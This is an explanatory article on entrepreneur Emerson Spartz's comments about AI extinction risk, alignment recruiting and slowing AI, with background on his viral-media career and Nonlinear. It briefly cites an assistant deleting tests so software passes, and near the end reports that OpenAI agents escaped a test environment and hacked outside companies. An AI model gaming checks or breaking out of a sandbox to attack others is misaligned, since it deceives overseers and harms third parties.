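# Emerson Spartz's public statements on AI extinction risk and slowing AI

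## Who Emerson Spartz is and how Spartz came to speak about AI

Emerson Spartz, born in 1987, is an American internet entrepreneur. He founded the Harry Potter fan site MuggleNet as a child and later built a company around viral stories. In 2021 he co-founded Nonlinear, an organisation that funds and starts projects meant to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous. His background is in publishing rather than research, and he has spoken about AI mostly within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Many of them work on AI because they think systems far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone.

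### From MuggleNet to Dose

Spartz started MuggleNet in 1999, at age 12, while being home-schooled in La Porte, Indiana. It grew into one of the largest Harry Potter sites. In *When content becomes a virus, the viral scientists ultimately win*, the media writer Ingram (2014) described how the proceeds paid for other sites devoted to memes, inspirational stories and amazing facts. Some were based on a single joke, such as SmartphOWNED, which collected garbled text messages, and Unfriendable, which collected Facebook mishaps.

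At the end of 2014 the company, then called Spartz Inc., had about 35 people in Chicago running thirty sites. Together the sites drew more than 60 million page views a month, about half of them on Dose.com, formerly called Brainwreck. Ingram put Gawker Media, a well-known group of blogs, at about 500 million, roughly eight times as many. Investors had put $8 million into Spartz's company the year before, and advertising had brought in several million more. Nearly all the traffic came through Facebook, and few readers needed to know whose site they were on. Ingram was responding to a New Yorker profile of Spartz that had horrified many journalists, partly because the company reused other people's material with little or no credit.

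A year later the company was called Dose, had 50 people, and had a much larger backer, the broadcaster Tribune Media. Tribune had just invested nearly $25 million when the journalism institute Poynter (2016) interviewed Spartz that January. Tribune could use Dose's software to test and distribute stories from its 42 local television stations, and would help Dose with sales in return. Spartz said the two main sites, Dose and OMG Facts, had 50 million unique visitors a month. (The 2014 figure counts pages rather than people, so comparing the two does not show growth or decline.) He described Dose as a technology company first and a media company second, with software that predicted which stories people would share.

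The danger of AI does not come up in that interview. Asked about President Obama's State of the Union address, Spartz said he did not follow current events much because there was little in the speech that he could affect. Five years later he was putting money and time into addressing the danger of AI.

There is no detailed record of what happened in between, and neither of Spartz's online biographies explains the move. On his own website, he describes only his media career, including $35 million of funding for Dose, a television programme called *Morning Dose* on CW stations, and speaking topics such as the science of viral content. He does not mention AI or Nonlinear there. His profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, lists Nonlinear at the top and leaves out the viral sites. In the forum's comments, Spartz mentions six TEDx talks and, in reply to someone else's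 idea, offers to help as an entrepreneur and a reader of history who is "very interested in AI governance", meaning the rules and institutions that might steer the technology.

### Nonlinear

The EA Forum's reference page *Nonlinear* lists an announcement of 18 March 2021 by Kat Woods, the organisation's other co-founder, who had earlier helped to start several charities. The organisation was then called the Nonlinear Fund, and its purpose was AI safety. Analysts would collect ideas for making AI safer, compare them and pick the best. Nonlinear would then fund the work through ordinary grants or requests for proposals. In a request for proposals, the funder describes a project, names a sum and waits for a team to come forward, rather than choosing among projects that somebody has already thought of, as grantmakers normally do.

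Readers of the announcement asked how two founders without a background in technical AI safety research could judge such ideas. Woods answered that Nonlinear would stick to non-technical work for now, such as hiring personal assistants to help AI safety experts get more done. The founders had also recruited a board of advisers to catch projects that might do harm. Spartz was to help run the organisation part time while also investing in start-ups.

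The organization later dropped "Fund" from its name because the staff wanted to launch their own projects as well as fund other people's. One was the Nonlinear Library, which offers EA writing in audio form. Another was a bounty platform, where a funder offers money for a task and pays whoever completes it. Spartz reported that it had paid out a few dozen bounties and wrote of wanting to expand the process a hundredfold. Woods also gave a talk on the Nonlinear Network, a scheme to connect funders with AI safety projects. The summary in Foresight Institute's *Kat Woods Nonlinear Network Information Session* lists "buying time for alignment research" among the talk's themes. That is an argument for slowing AI, but it comes from Woods's talk and is not evidence of Spartz's views.

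Nonlinear's focus has moved back and forth between AI safety and existential risk in general. Existential risk ("x-risk" on forums) covers anything that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so a severe enough pandemic or a nuclear war may qualify along with AI. Spartz has called Nonlinear an "x-risk incubator", which need not mean that AI is its only concern, or even its main one in a given year.

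By December 2023, according to the EA Forum page, Nonlinear had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund, two grantmakers with an interest in such risks. Spartz was also giving a six-figure sum each year. Nonlinear's present condition is harder to establish because those are the latest dated figures, and the forum profile that lists Spartz as "Co-founder @ Nonlinear" is undated and doesn't describe the current role. A 2023 post made allegations about Nonlinear's treatment of staff. Nonlinear contests them, and Spartz wrote that it disputed at least 85 of the post's claims.

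Spartz's publicly available statements on AI are a handful of forum comments. In the longest, on the EA Forum, he calls for more people to work on AI alignment. In shorter ones, he worries about pessimism in the movement, praises a proposal for slowing AI, and, in the LessWrong discussion *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, reacts to that 2023 talk by one of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe. The account of his views here is based on those comments, and the account of his ideas about persuasion also draws on what he told journalists while he ran Dose.

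### The terms of the debate

*AI alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. For example, a programmer might tell an AI assistant to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the assistant might delete the tests. Alignment researchers look for ways to train systems that fix the software instead. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety, for example by training a larger model on more chips.

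The two are hard to separate. An assistant that understands what the programmer meant is safer, but it is also a better product, and the revenue funds a more powerful successor. The physicist Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people.) Spartz has similarly conceded that it is plausible the alignment field as a whole has so far done more harm than good.

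*Extinction risk* is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Nielsen thinks the power that superintelligence would confer, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop, are a more basic problem than a system slipping out of control. Even a perfectly obedient system could help someone design a lethal virus. Nielsen thinks the usual picture of AI turning on people has misled many readers, who find a rogue machine implausible and so dismiss the danger too.

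*Slowing* means any measure that delays more capable AI, from voluntary restraint to regulation. Spartz praised one such proposal, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), which suggested a worldwide limit on how fast the computation used in the largest training runs may grow. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so growth of 0.2 OOMs a year multiplies the permitted computation by 10 to the power 0.2, or about 1.58, every year, doubling it roughly every 18 months. The actual rate at the time was about 0.5 OOMs a year, slightly more than a tripling. Over a decade, computation would grow a hundredfold under the limit and a hundred-thousandfold at the 0.5 OOM rate.

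Nardo fixed the starting point at 10^24 operations in 2022. The ceiling for any later year is therefore

log₁₀(operations) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022).

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The ceiling for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24, less than a quarter of that, and it would not reach GPT-4's level until early 2029. Nardo deliberately chose a start date in the past, because a limit that started from the day of agreement would reward whoever dragged out the negotiations.

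A *pause* halts the training of AI systems above a certain level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* wanted a pause instead of Nardo's steady growth, to last until researchers had made some measurable progress in understanding the systems. Nardo acknowledged that the proposed limit would also be "an effective moratorium" on anything beyond GPT-4 until 2029, so a rule that only slows the field as a whole can still stop the leading companies for years.

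### Four claims that need separate arguments

People who write about AI danger often don't distinguish between saying that AI could cause human extinction, that it probably will, that its development should slow down, and that it should pause. The first two are forecasts. Getting from them to the last two, which are policies, also requires a judgment about whether delay would reduce the danger and what its drawbacks would be.

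The most widely endorsed of these claims is that AI *could* cause extinction. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MPR News reported in *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman's signature shows how little the statement commits anyone to. It gives no probability and doesn't call for a stop, so a person could sign it and keep building the systems in question.

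That AI *probably will* cause extinction is a much stronger claim, and the same expert may make it at one time but not another. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and then, in April 2024, as putting the existential threat at more than 50%. Only the later figure amounts to "probably", and it came without the 20-year limit, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The claim can also be conditional. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thought that, without a change of course, extinction or complete loss of human power could be more likely than not.

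A person can want AI to slow down without believing either forecast. Nardo deliberately gave no justification for the growth limit so that people with different reasons could support it. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* includes time for the economy to absorb existing systems among the benefits, so people worried about jobs could support the limit along with people worried about extinction. Spartz's praise for the proposal is therefore evidence that he was open to slowing AI, but weak evidence of how likely he thinks disaster is.

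*Stop AI Now*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for a pause now because stopping will be harder later. Each day, AI companies get richer and AI becomes more embedded in society and infrastructure, so it is unsafe to assume that executives will be able to halt when they see a dangerous model. This argument would have force even for a reader who put the chance of extinction well below half. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the EA Forum, accepts that human extinction is technically a new kind of risk but still rejects a pause. It predicts that AI will drive most future growth in living standards, and compares stopping it now with stopping electricity in 1880.

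## The argument about AI danger and what it implies for slowing down

In spring 2023, Spartz posted a comment of about 130 words calling for more people to work on AI alignment. He was responding to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI. Another reader objected to the comment's rousing tone, but Spartz also makes an argument in it with several steps.

Spartz says that about 100,000 people do capabilities research and 300 do alignment research. He concludes that humanity has not yet tried to solve alignment, which gives him hope. Some people stay out of the field because an alignment researcher can accidentally speed up AI. He sympathises with them, and even finds it plausible that the whole field has so far done more harm than good. But he argues that with so many people already working on capabilities, one more is "a drop in the bucket". He urges anyone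 still holding back to post their idea or fill out their fundraising application now.

### Where the figures come from

Both figures come from Aschenbrenner, who offered them as guesses. For capabilities, he started from ICML, a machine learning conference that had 30,000 attendees in 2021, and judged it plausible that at least 100,000 people worldwide did research on machine learning or AI. The 300 was someone else's recent estimate of the number of full-time technical safety researchers, which he found plausible "if we're counting generously". In an earlier post, Kat Woods of Nonlinear had estimated about 150, half as many.

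The 100,000 figure counts everyone who does machine learning, including people who use it to predict crop yields or read X-rays, and most of them have little effect on how soon somebody builds a dangerous system. Aschenbrenner also gave a figure for OpenAI, which was much closer to building one. It then had about 400 employees, 7 of whom worked on scalable alignment, which means methods that would still work on systems smarter than the people supervising them. That is one in 57, compared with one in 333 worldwide. Not all of the 400 were researchers, so the share of OpenAI's researchers working on scalable alignment was higher still.

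These numbers are from early 2023 and are not a reliable count of either field today. Even if alignment grew to 1,000 researchers while capabilities still had 100,000, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

### Has humanity tried yet?

Being outnumbered 333 to 1 could be a reason for hope, because we can learn little from the failure of a weak attempt. Aschenbrenner argued that all the effort put into alignment up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so we should not conclude much from its failure to solve a harder problem.

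As a hypothetical example, suppose a person is 50% confident that alignment can be solved, and thinks that if it can, 300 people had only a 10% chance of finding the solution by now. Their failure should then lower the person's confidence only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

But this only protects hope that somebody already had, and one commenter under Aschenbrenner's essay had very little. The commenter argued that people, companies and countries are not aligned with each other, and asked why anyone should expect an AI to be aligned with all of them. Worse, in the commenter's view, the belief that a solution is coming encourages companies to go ahead at full speed. Another reader replied that this standard is too high, because a superintelligence that carried out the will of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. The lower standard is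 the relevant one for extinction, since a system could disappoint most of humanity without killing anybody, but it may still be hard to meet. A further commenter doubted that human goals would survive a long chain of AIs, each designing its successor, even if every AI in the chain looked fine at the time.

Aschenbrenner criticized alignment research itself as well as the small number of people doing it. He reviewed the main lines of research and thought most were either too far from real AI systems or likely to fail on superhuman ones. He wanted the world's best machine learning researchers in a project on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID vaccines. Spartz took the ratio from this essay and addressed it to people with an unposted idea in a Google Doc. That is a much wider invitation, and its value depends on whether ordinary recruits can help.

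### The drop in the bucket

One recruit raises the number of alignment researchers by 1/300, or 0.33%. If the recruit also accidentally contributes as much to capabilities as an average capabilities researcher does on purpose, that adds 1/100,000, or 0.001%, to capabilities. The proportional gain to alignment is 333 times the gain to capabilities. Anyone who thinks a 1% boost to alignment does about as much good as a 1% boost to capabilities does harm should want the recruit to join.

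The trouble comes from what Spartz concedes. If 300 people together have done more harm than good, then so has the average one of them, and so will the next person to join, if that person is average too. The size of the capabilities field makes no difference. To see why, write G for the good that all 300 alignment researchers do and H for the harm that all 100,000 capabilities researchers do. Let k be the number of average capabilities researchers that one alignment researcher accidentally amounts to. A recruit does more good than harm when

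G/300 > k × H/100,000.

Multiplying both sides by 300 gives the condition for the whole alignment field to do more good than harm. If the field fails this test, so does an average recruit. The harm one recruit does is small, but it may still exceed the good.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with the idea that each recruit unintentionally advances capabilities only as much as one capabilities researcher would. At that rate, the whole field of 300 would have added 0.3% to the capabilities effort, which would outweigh the field's own work only if that work were nearly worthless. Somebody who finds "net negative" plausible probably has bigger side effects in mind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the obvious candidate. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. It is an alignment technique, and Aschenbrenner reported that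 all the labs were using it or something like it on their current models, including ChatGPT. It also helped turn those models into products that people wanted to use.

Everybody can use a technique like that, so it can add more than one extra researcher would. An idea that makes 100,000 researchers 0.01% more productive is worth ten extra researchers, and one that makes them 1% more productive is worth a thousand. On the one-for-one valuation above, the break-even point is about 0.33%. The drop-in-the-bucket comparison is therefore a poor guide for the person Spartz tells to post an idea, and fits someone working quietly on a small problem much better.

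The word "now" in his comment ("there are 100,000 capabilities researchers now!") suggests a good reply. When few people worked on AI, an alignment researcher who published a clever trick might have brought dangerous systems noticeably closer. Among 100,000 researchers, somebody else would probably have found the trick soon afterwards. If so, k has fallen, and judging the next recruit by the field's past record is too pessimistic. Each person may also do more good than before, since a field of 300 should have easier problems left to solve than a field of 100,000. Newcomers can also learn from what went wrong, and might, for example, choose to test models for dangerous abilities rather than make chatbots more helpful.

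With that reply, the conclusion still holds for some recruits. But the choice of work then matters more than the number of workers, and the comment contains no advice on what to work on. The reply also works only if the crowded part of the field is the dangerous part. OpenAI had 400 people, so one more was an increase of 0.25%, not far below the 0.33% increase from adding one person to alignment worldwide.

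### Whether more people would solve it

Kat Woods had argued at greater length for more researchers in the earlier Nonlinear post, which Amber Dawn Ace wrote up from Woods's ideas. About 150 people were working full time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade before. Big scientific discoveries usually take thousands or tens of thousands of people, often over decades, so it would have been surprising if 150 had got far. Woods thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands of researchers. She also pointed out that experts are bad at predicting breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. Spartz's comment starts from the same premise as the post, that there has been little progress because little effort has gone into the problem.

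One commenter on Woods's post rejected the link between headcount and progress, arguing that a company with a hard technical problem sends its best people and supports them well rather than sending 10,000. The commenter said that many of those most likely to make headway on alignment were busy dealing with newcomers, and that leading researchers complained their working environment had got worse as the field grew. People in a large field with no agreed measure of success would also pursue the wrong goals. As an example, the commenter said cognitive psychologists had pursued statistically significant results so hard that their field produced less insight than Daniel Kahneman did alone. The commenter also said many newcomers to alignment ended up doing capabilities research under another name. If that is right, k is large for the people Spartz was urging to join.

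Woods answered that she was imagining hundreds of separate organisations rather than one huge one. She argued that more people would try more approaches, and that it would be very surprising if about 150 people were the ideal number. The commenter was not persuaded, because separate groups can still all do the same thing. The commenter said that during the pandemic, health authorities around the world switched to similar policies within weeks, and none would allow trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines. Start-ups differ from each other partly because financial results eventually show who was right, the commenter argued, and alignment has no similar test. The commenter saw plenty of new research groups but hardly any research agendas less than five years old. Woods agreed that the field could not yet make good use of 10,000 people and called this a problem worth solving.

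Most of this exchange is about 10,000 people, whereas Spartz was addressing whoever might join next. One extra person won't make a field of 300 conformist, but supervising that person takes time from others. If a recruit takes up four hours a week of somebody ten times as productive, the lost work equals everything the recruit can contribute in a 40-hour week. The case for joining is therefore much stronger for people who can work without much help or find a mentor with time to spare.

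### Extinction, slowing and the 2023 pause letter

The argument so far does not depend on how likely disaster is. In *All of Emerson Spartz's Comments + Replies*, the EA Forum's list of his contributions, Spartz gives no probability of extinction and does not call for a pause. He is not known to have done either in a post on X, a talk or an interview.

Spartz's remarks fit the claim that AI *could* cause extinction better than the claim that it *probably will*. When he writes "We've had enough fire alarms", he assumes that the danger is real, which is close to the first claim, although he doesn't use the word "extinction". Nothing he has written amounts to the second claim. He writes that the ratio is why he still has hope, but someone could write that whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 60%. In a follow-up, he uses the phrase "the default outcome" to mean that members of the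 EA movement will become too gloomy to act and that other people will take over the work. The phrase could be misread, because it often means catastrophe in writing about AI.

The only clear evidence of Spartz's view on slowing AI is his praise for the proposed limit on the growth of training computation. His interest in AI governance is compatible with slowing but doesn't commit him to it, since someone can study rules for AI without wanting to delay it.

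A signature from Spartz on the best-known call for a pause would be stronger evidence of his position on slowing AI. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange this quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to develop shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. AI development in general could continue.

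The signatories also wanted limits on how fast training computation grows. They quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree on such limits, and replied, "That point is now." The letter could be read as support for the kind of growth limit that Spartz praised.

There is no sign that Spartz signed the letter, but the evidence is limited. He is not among the first 1,330 or so names in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy, but those are only about 4% of the letter's 31,810 signatures, so he could easily have signed later. Even a listed name would not prove that he signed. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported that the name of OpenAI's Sam Altman briefly appeared on the list and then disappeared, and that TIME could not verify every signature.

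A signature from Spartz would also have left his view on extinction unclear. The AI researcher Gary Marcus signed, and told Perrigo that it was unwise to blunder so quickly into uncharted territory with so much at stake. More than three years later, Marcus still saw cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Simeon Campos, who ran the safety start-up SaferAI, wanted a slowdown to give society time to adapt and researchers time to develop provably safe designs.

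The word "pause" is also ambiguous. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. It has 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. According to The Decoder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". A person might reject a pause by name but accept this proposal, or the reverse, which is another reason not to guess at Spartz's position.

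### Recruits and days of delay

Recruiting gives alignment more researchers, while slowing AI gives the existing researchers more time. The two can be compared in the same unit, but this comparison is only an illustration, and Spartz has not made it.

With 300 alignment researchers, delaying dangerous AI by a month adds 300 researcher-months of work. One recruit who stays for five years adds 60, as much as a six-day delay. A six-month pause would add 1,800, as much as 30 such recruits.

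The harm a recruit might do can also be measured in time. Speeding up capabilities by 0.001% for five years brings dangerous AI about 26 minutes closer. Gaining six days and losing 26 minutes is an excellent trade, which shows why the "drop in the bucket" image is so appealing. But a recruit whose ideas sped up capabilities by 0.33% over the same period would cancel the entire six-day gain.

These sums assume that the newcomer is as good as an established researcher from the first day, stays for all five years before the danger arrives, and takes up nobody else's time. They also assume that the 300 find equally useful work during a delay, although some of them may need to experiment on systems that nobody is allowed to build. The delay also has to last. Companies could stockpile chips and ideas during a pause and then catch up quickly, or a rival country could carry on. One commenter under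 Aschenbrenner's essay worried that slowing AI in the United States would help China draw level and make a dangerous race more likely. Finally, more work has to be able to bring a solution to alignment closer. If it can't, the recruit's 60 months achieve nothing, but the delay still gives people more years before the danger arrives.

The larger the field, the more a delay is worth relative to one recruit. With 1,000 researchers, a month's delay yields 1,000 researcher-months, and one recruit adds less than a two-day delay would. Successful recruiting therefore makes slowing more valuable, so people who agree with Spartz about recruiting have a reason to care about delay.

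The sums leave out who can bring any of this about. A reader of Spartz's comment could fill out an application that week, but nobody can delay an industry alone. Suppose 1,000 people campaign for a six-month pause and have a 10% chance of getting it. The expected gain is 180 researcher-months, or about five days of research for each campaigner. By this measure, the campaign is worthwhile if it takes each of them a weekend, but not if it takes a year. Most people can't do alignment research, so campaigning may be the only one of the two options open to them. The commenter who doubted that alignment was solvable used the figure of 100,000 to argue this way, saying that the people building AI are few compared with the eight billion who could stop them.

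In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the breach may have crossed the line at which OpenAI had pledged to stop until it had better controls. In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until there are safety rules, but it has not become law.

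## Writing to move people: tone and audience

Long before he tried to recruit alignment researchers, Spartz made his living by working out what people share with their friends. He told The New Yorker, in a remark Ingram quoted in 2014, that "if it gets shared, it's quality." He also compared popular stories to viruses, saying that building a virus from scratch is slow and that it is much more efficient to take one that already spreads, "mutate it a tiny bit" and expose new people to it. His company had found that original lists took longer to put together and that people were no more likely to click on them.

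Many journalists disliked both ideas. An item that is already spreading usually belongs to somebody else, and the source typically got a small link near the bottom of the page or no link. A test based on sharing also leaves out most of what journalists mean by quality, including truth, so a false story passes if it spreads. Ingram accepted that the lack of credit was arguably unethical, but he partly defended the test. He argued that an excellent article that never reaches readers has failed in some sense, and that Spartz was learning how to reach them while many newspapers were not. He added that many readers don't care where a story came from, or even whether it is true.

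By 2016 Spartz had firm views on which emotions make people share stories. He told Poynter that people share positive stories far more than negative ones, mostly to promote themselves. He said anger was the exception and could push sharing extremely high. Anxiety, depression and sadness, he said, don't "inspire you to get out of a chair and share something". He called all three low-arousal emotions, although psychologists usually class anxiety, like anger, as high-arousal. His software produced dozens of headlines for the same story and quickly found the one that worked best, and if an editor chose a weak story, algorithms corrected the mistake.

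He also described a kind of writing that his business could not pay for. The interviewer's wife had written a prize-winning series on the death penalty in Illinois. Spartz said such a series might never have a huge audience but could still do good if the right people read it and acted.

### The editing rules

Spartz twice posted the same advice on the EA Forum, drawn from his years of managing writers and editors. He suggested removing fluff by imagining that someone is paying you $1,000 for every word you cut. He also recommended turning commas into full stops, breaking up long paragraphs, and putting the important points in bold or italics, because most people just skim. He said his writers could typically cut 20–50% of a text with minimal loss of information.

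How well this works for AI risk depends on which words go. Here is an invented sentence of 56 words:

> Forecasts like this are unreliable, but it seems possible that AI systems will eventually become more capable than people. If that happens before researchers have found a dependable way to control them, some of those systems could perhaps cause a catastrophe, which in the worst case might include human extinction.

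Following the rules gives something like this:

> AI systems may become more capable than people. If that happens before researchers can reliably control them, the result could be a catastrophe. **At worst, it could kill everyone.**

The edit removes 27 words, or 48%, and most of them were unnecessary. "Seems possible" and "might" hedge one claim twice, and "perhaps", "a chance" and "could" hedge another three times. The condition is also easier to find now that it starts a sentence. But the edit also cuts the warning about unreliable forecasts and the word "eventually", which allowed that the change could be far off. The bold type may do more harm than the cuts, because someone who skims will see that AI could kill everyone and miss the "if".

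An editor who was really earning $1,000 a word would keep going:

> AI could outsmart us. We can't control it. **It could kill everyone.**

Cutting the "if" earns another imaginary $17,000, the same as cutting a "perhaps", but it turns a condition into a statement of fact.

Spartz posted one copy of his rules under a guide by an editor who reviews drafts for LessWrong, and the guide handles this problem better. The editor advises writers to hedge each claim only as much as necessary and never to hedge it twice in the same way. The editor also gives "fire alarm" as an example of a term that writers on AI get wrong, since the essay that introduced it argued that there will be no fire alarm, meaning no clear signal that tells everybody it is time to act. Spartz later wrote "We've had enough fire alarms" in his appeal for alignment researchers. The line is easy to remember, but a reader who knows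 the essay can't tell whether he is disagreeing with it or just using the everyday phrase.

### The argument over tone

Spartz expected the appeal to annoy people. He began by saying that his tone "usually gets downvoted". A reader whom he addresses as Sanjay replied that the comment looked like an attempt to "be inspirational" rather than to share a useful insight or ask a question. Sanjay recognised that inspiration could have value but wasn't looking for it in the comments.

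Spartz answered that he had tried to do both. He thought "doomerism", his word for intense pessimism about surviving advanced AI, had become so strong that it needed balancing with some inspiration. He worried that otherwise EAs would be "frozen into inaction" and people outside the movement would take over.

He was also confused because an earlier comment by Sanjay had encouraged him to write more boldly. Sanjay had liked that *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) took a stance instead of hedging throughout. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Spartz, who founded the Harry Potter site MuggleNet, said that he loved EA's "truth seeking culture" but wished it were more acceptable to add "a bit of Gryffindor to balance out the Ravenclaw". In the books, Gryffindor house prizes courage and Ravenclaw house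 prizes learning.

Sanjay's two reactions are consistent, though, because someone can want bold claims without wanting a pep talk. Aschenbrenner took a stance on particular lines of research and gave reasons that a reader could check or dispute. Spartz spent most of his comment urging people who already accept the problem to act.

Other readers were divided. One asked what could be wrong with inspiration, since the movement hopes to inspire people to give and act. Evan Gaensbauer shared Spartz's worry about doomerism and feared it could become a "terminal disease" for the EA community, but was less sure that it would be bad for outsiders to take over. Gaensbauer also questioned the line "we are the cavalry", because it was unclear who "we" were. Some people in AI safety wanted more independence from EA because its reputation put off potential recruits, and Gaensbauer thought much of the existing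 cavalry might be more trouble than it was worth. On that view, rousing the forum's readers could strengthen the wrong group.

Aschenbrenner's essay met a similar objection. A forum moderator chose to feature it, partly because it was accessible and made specific claims that others could disagree with. One commenter called this a bad decision, arguing that Aschenbrenner had caricatured other researchers' work and seemed to want to persuade more than explain. Another was impressed by the essay but baffled that LessWrong's readers had received it much less warmly. The two sites share many readers, so even a small change of audience can alter how people respond to a confident tone.

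Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that pessimism stops people from acting, and fear can prompt people to act. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, an introduction for sceptical newcomers, Mike describes finding *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, "a scary read". Mike went on to books, a course and research papers, and decided to move into AI safety as a career. But being frightened is different from being hopeless. Mike tells readers that they can still influence what happens, while Spartz was worried about people who no longer believe they can.

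### A viral comment?

Parts of the appeal look like the method Spartz described to The New Yorker, though this is an interpretation and he has not made the connection himself. He took a striking number already in front of his readers, the researcher ratio, and changed what it meant. Aschenbrenner had used it to challenge complacency, and Spartz presented it as a reason for hope. He may have done the same with an image. Aschenbrenner wrote, "There's no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day." Spartz also says that no cavalry is coming, but he tells readers that they are the cavalry. This makes a discouraging message flattering, which fits his view that people spread positive things that reflect well on them.

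The layout follows his editing rules too. The comment has 131 words in seven paragraphs, none longer than two sentences, and it ends with "It's time to act."

The comparison has limits. Comments normally repeat numbers and phrases from the post above them, and everyone there could see the essay, so the old complaint about missing credit doesn't apply. Spartz also kept a sentence that a viral editor would have cut first. At 34 words it is the longest in the comment, and in it he concedes that the alignment field may have done more harm than good. He also wrote for very few people, since hardly anyone outside the movement has an alignment idea in a Google Doc or a fundraising application to fill out. In that respect the comment is more like the death penalty series, where reaching the right readers mattered more than reaching many.

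Mike's introduction, written for the general public, is closer in form to viral publishing. Many paragraphs are a single sentence, and nine numbered steps with emoji lead to "Game over" and a skull. Mike quotes the head of the AI company Anthropic as putting the chance that AI threatens humanity at 10–25%, then averages this to "1 in 6". The single figure is easier to remember than a range, but it hides how uncertain the estimate was, and a newcomer could easily mistake one executive's midpoint for a scientific finding.

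The researcher ratio also appears here, as about 300 to 1, in answer to a reader who assumes that enough people are already working on safety. Mike compares the situation to building a rocket to Mars with 99.9% of the resources spent on making it fly and 0.1% on landing it. A ratio of 300 to 1 would be 99.7% and 0.3%. The rocket's figures match another of Mike's claims, that the United States spends 1,000 times as much money on AI progress as on safety. When asking forum members for feedback, Mike mentioned having since learned more about whether language models alone could lead to AGI and how far the timing depends on investment, and planned to save this for other posts. Leaving it out of a first introduction is reasonable if readers return for the later posts.

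A style that works on the public may put off the people Spartz was addressing. One EA Forum contributor argued that effective altruism appeals to people who have "left the indignation market" and learned to ignore emotional or clickbait arguments. Writers should therefore not just copy whatever spreads best, though the same contributor saw a lot of untapped potential in shorter pieces.

### Spartz's regard for accuracy

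In 2023 another forum member worried about Spartz himself, writing that the New Yorker profile portrays someone who puts other things ahead of "epistemics and a healthy information ecosystem", meaning careful reasoning and sources that people can trust. The critic cautioned that such profiles are often inaccurate and that this one was nine years old, but added that Spartz apparently didn't think it too bad, since he advertises it on his website. Spartz does introduce himself there as "The Virologist", a kinder nickname than the magazine's other one for him, "King of Clickbait".

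The profile is evidence of how Spartz ran an entertainment business, but his comments on AI are better evidence of how he treats claims about AI. That evidence is mixed. He dropped the "plausibly" from Aschenbrenner's estimate of the number of capabilities researchers and called the comparison "this stat", which makes a guess sound like a measurement. But he also volunteered the concession about the alignment field, which weakens his own argument more than anything else in the comment.

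When Spartz was criticized himself, he wanted more detail and more patient readers. In the dispute over the 2023 allegations about Nonlinear, he wrote that a single rebuttal had taken hours to prepare. He complained that his answer to an accusation might appear 8,000 words after it, and that people who missed his comments mistook a summary at the bottom of the post for Nonlinear's whole response. He asked for a notice at the top, and the post's author made an edit there.

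At least one reader criticised Spartz's interest in a book about manipulative tactics, then apologised after reaching his explanation later in the post. Spartz said he had recommended the book so that people could protect themselves from such tactics, and called this "Defense Against the Dark Arts", after a class in Harry Potter. Another commenter was still uneasy and asked whether he meant that using the tactics defensively was sometimes acceptable.

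His complaint about the post and his editing rules are both based on the observation that most people skim. A reader who gives up before reaching a reply 8,000 words down may also miss the "if" in the sentence before the bold type.
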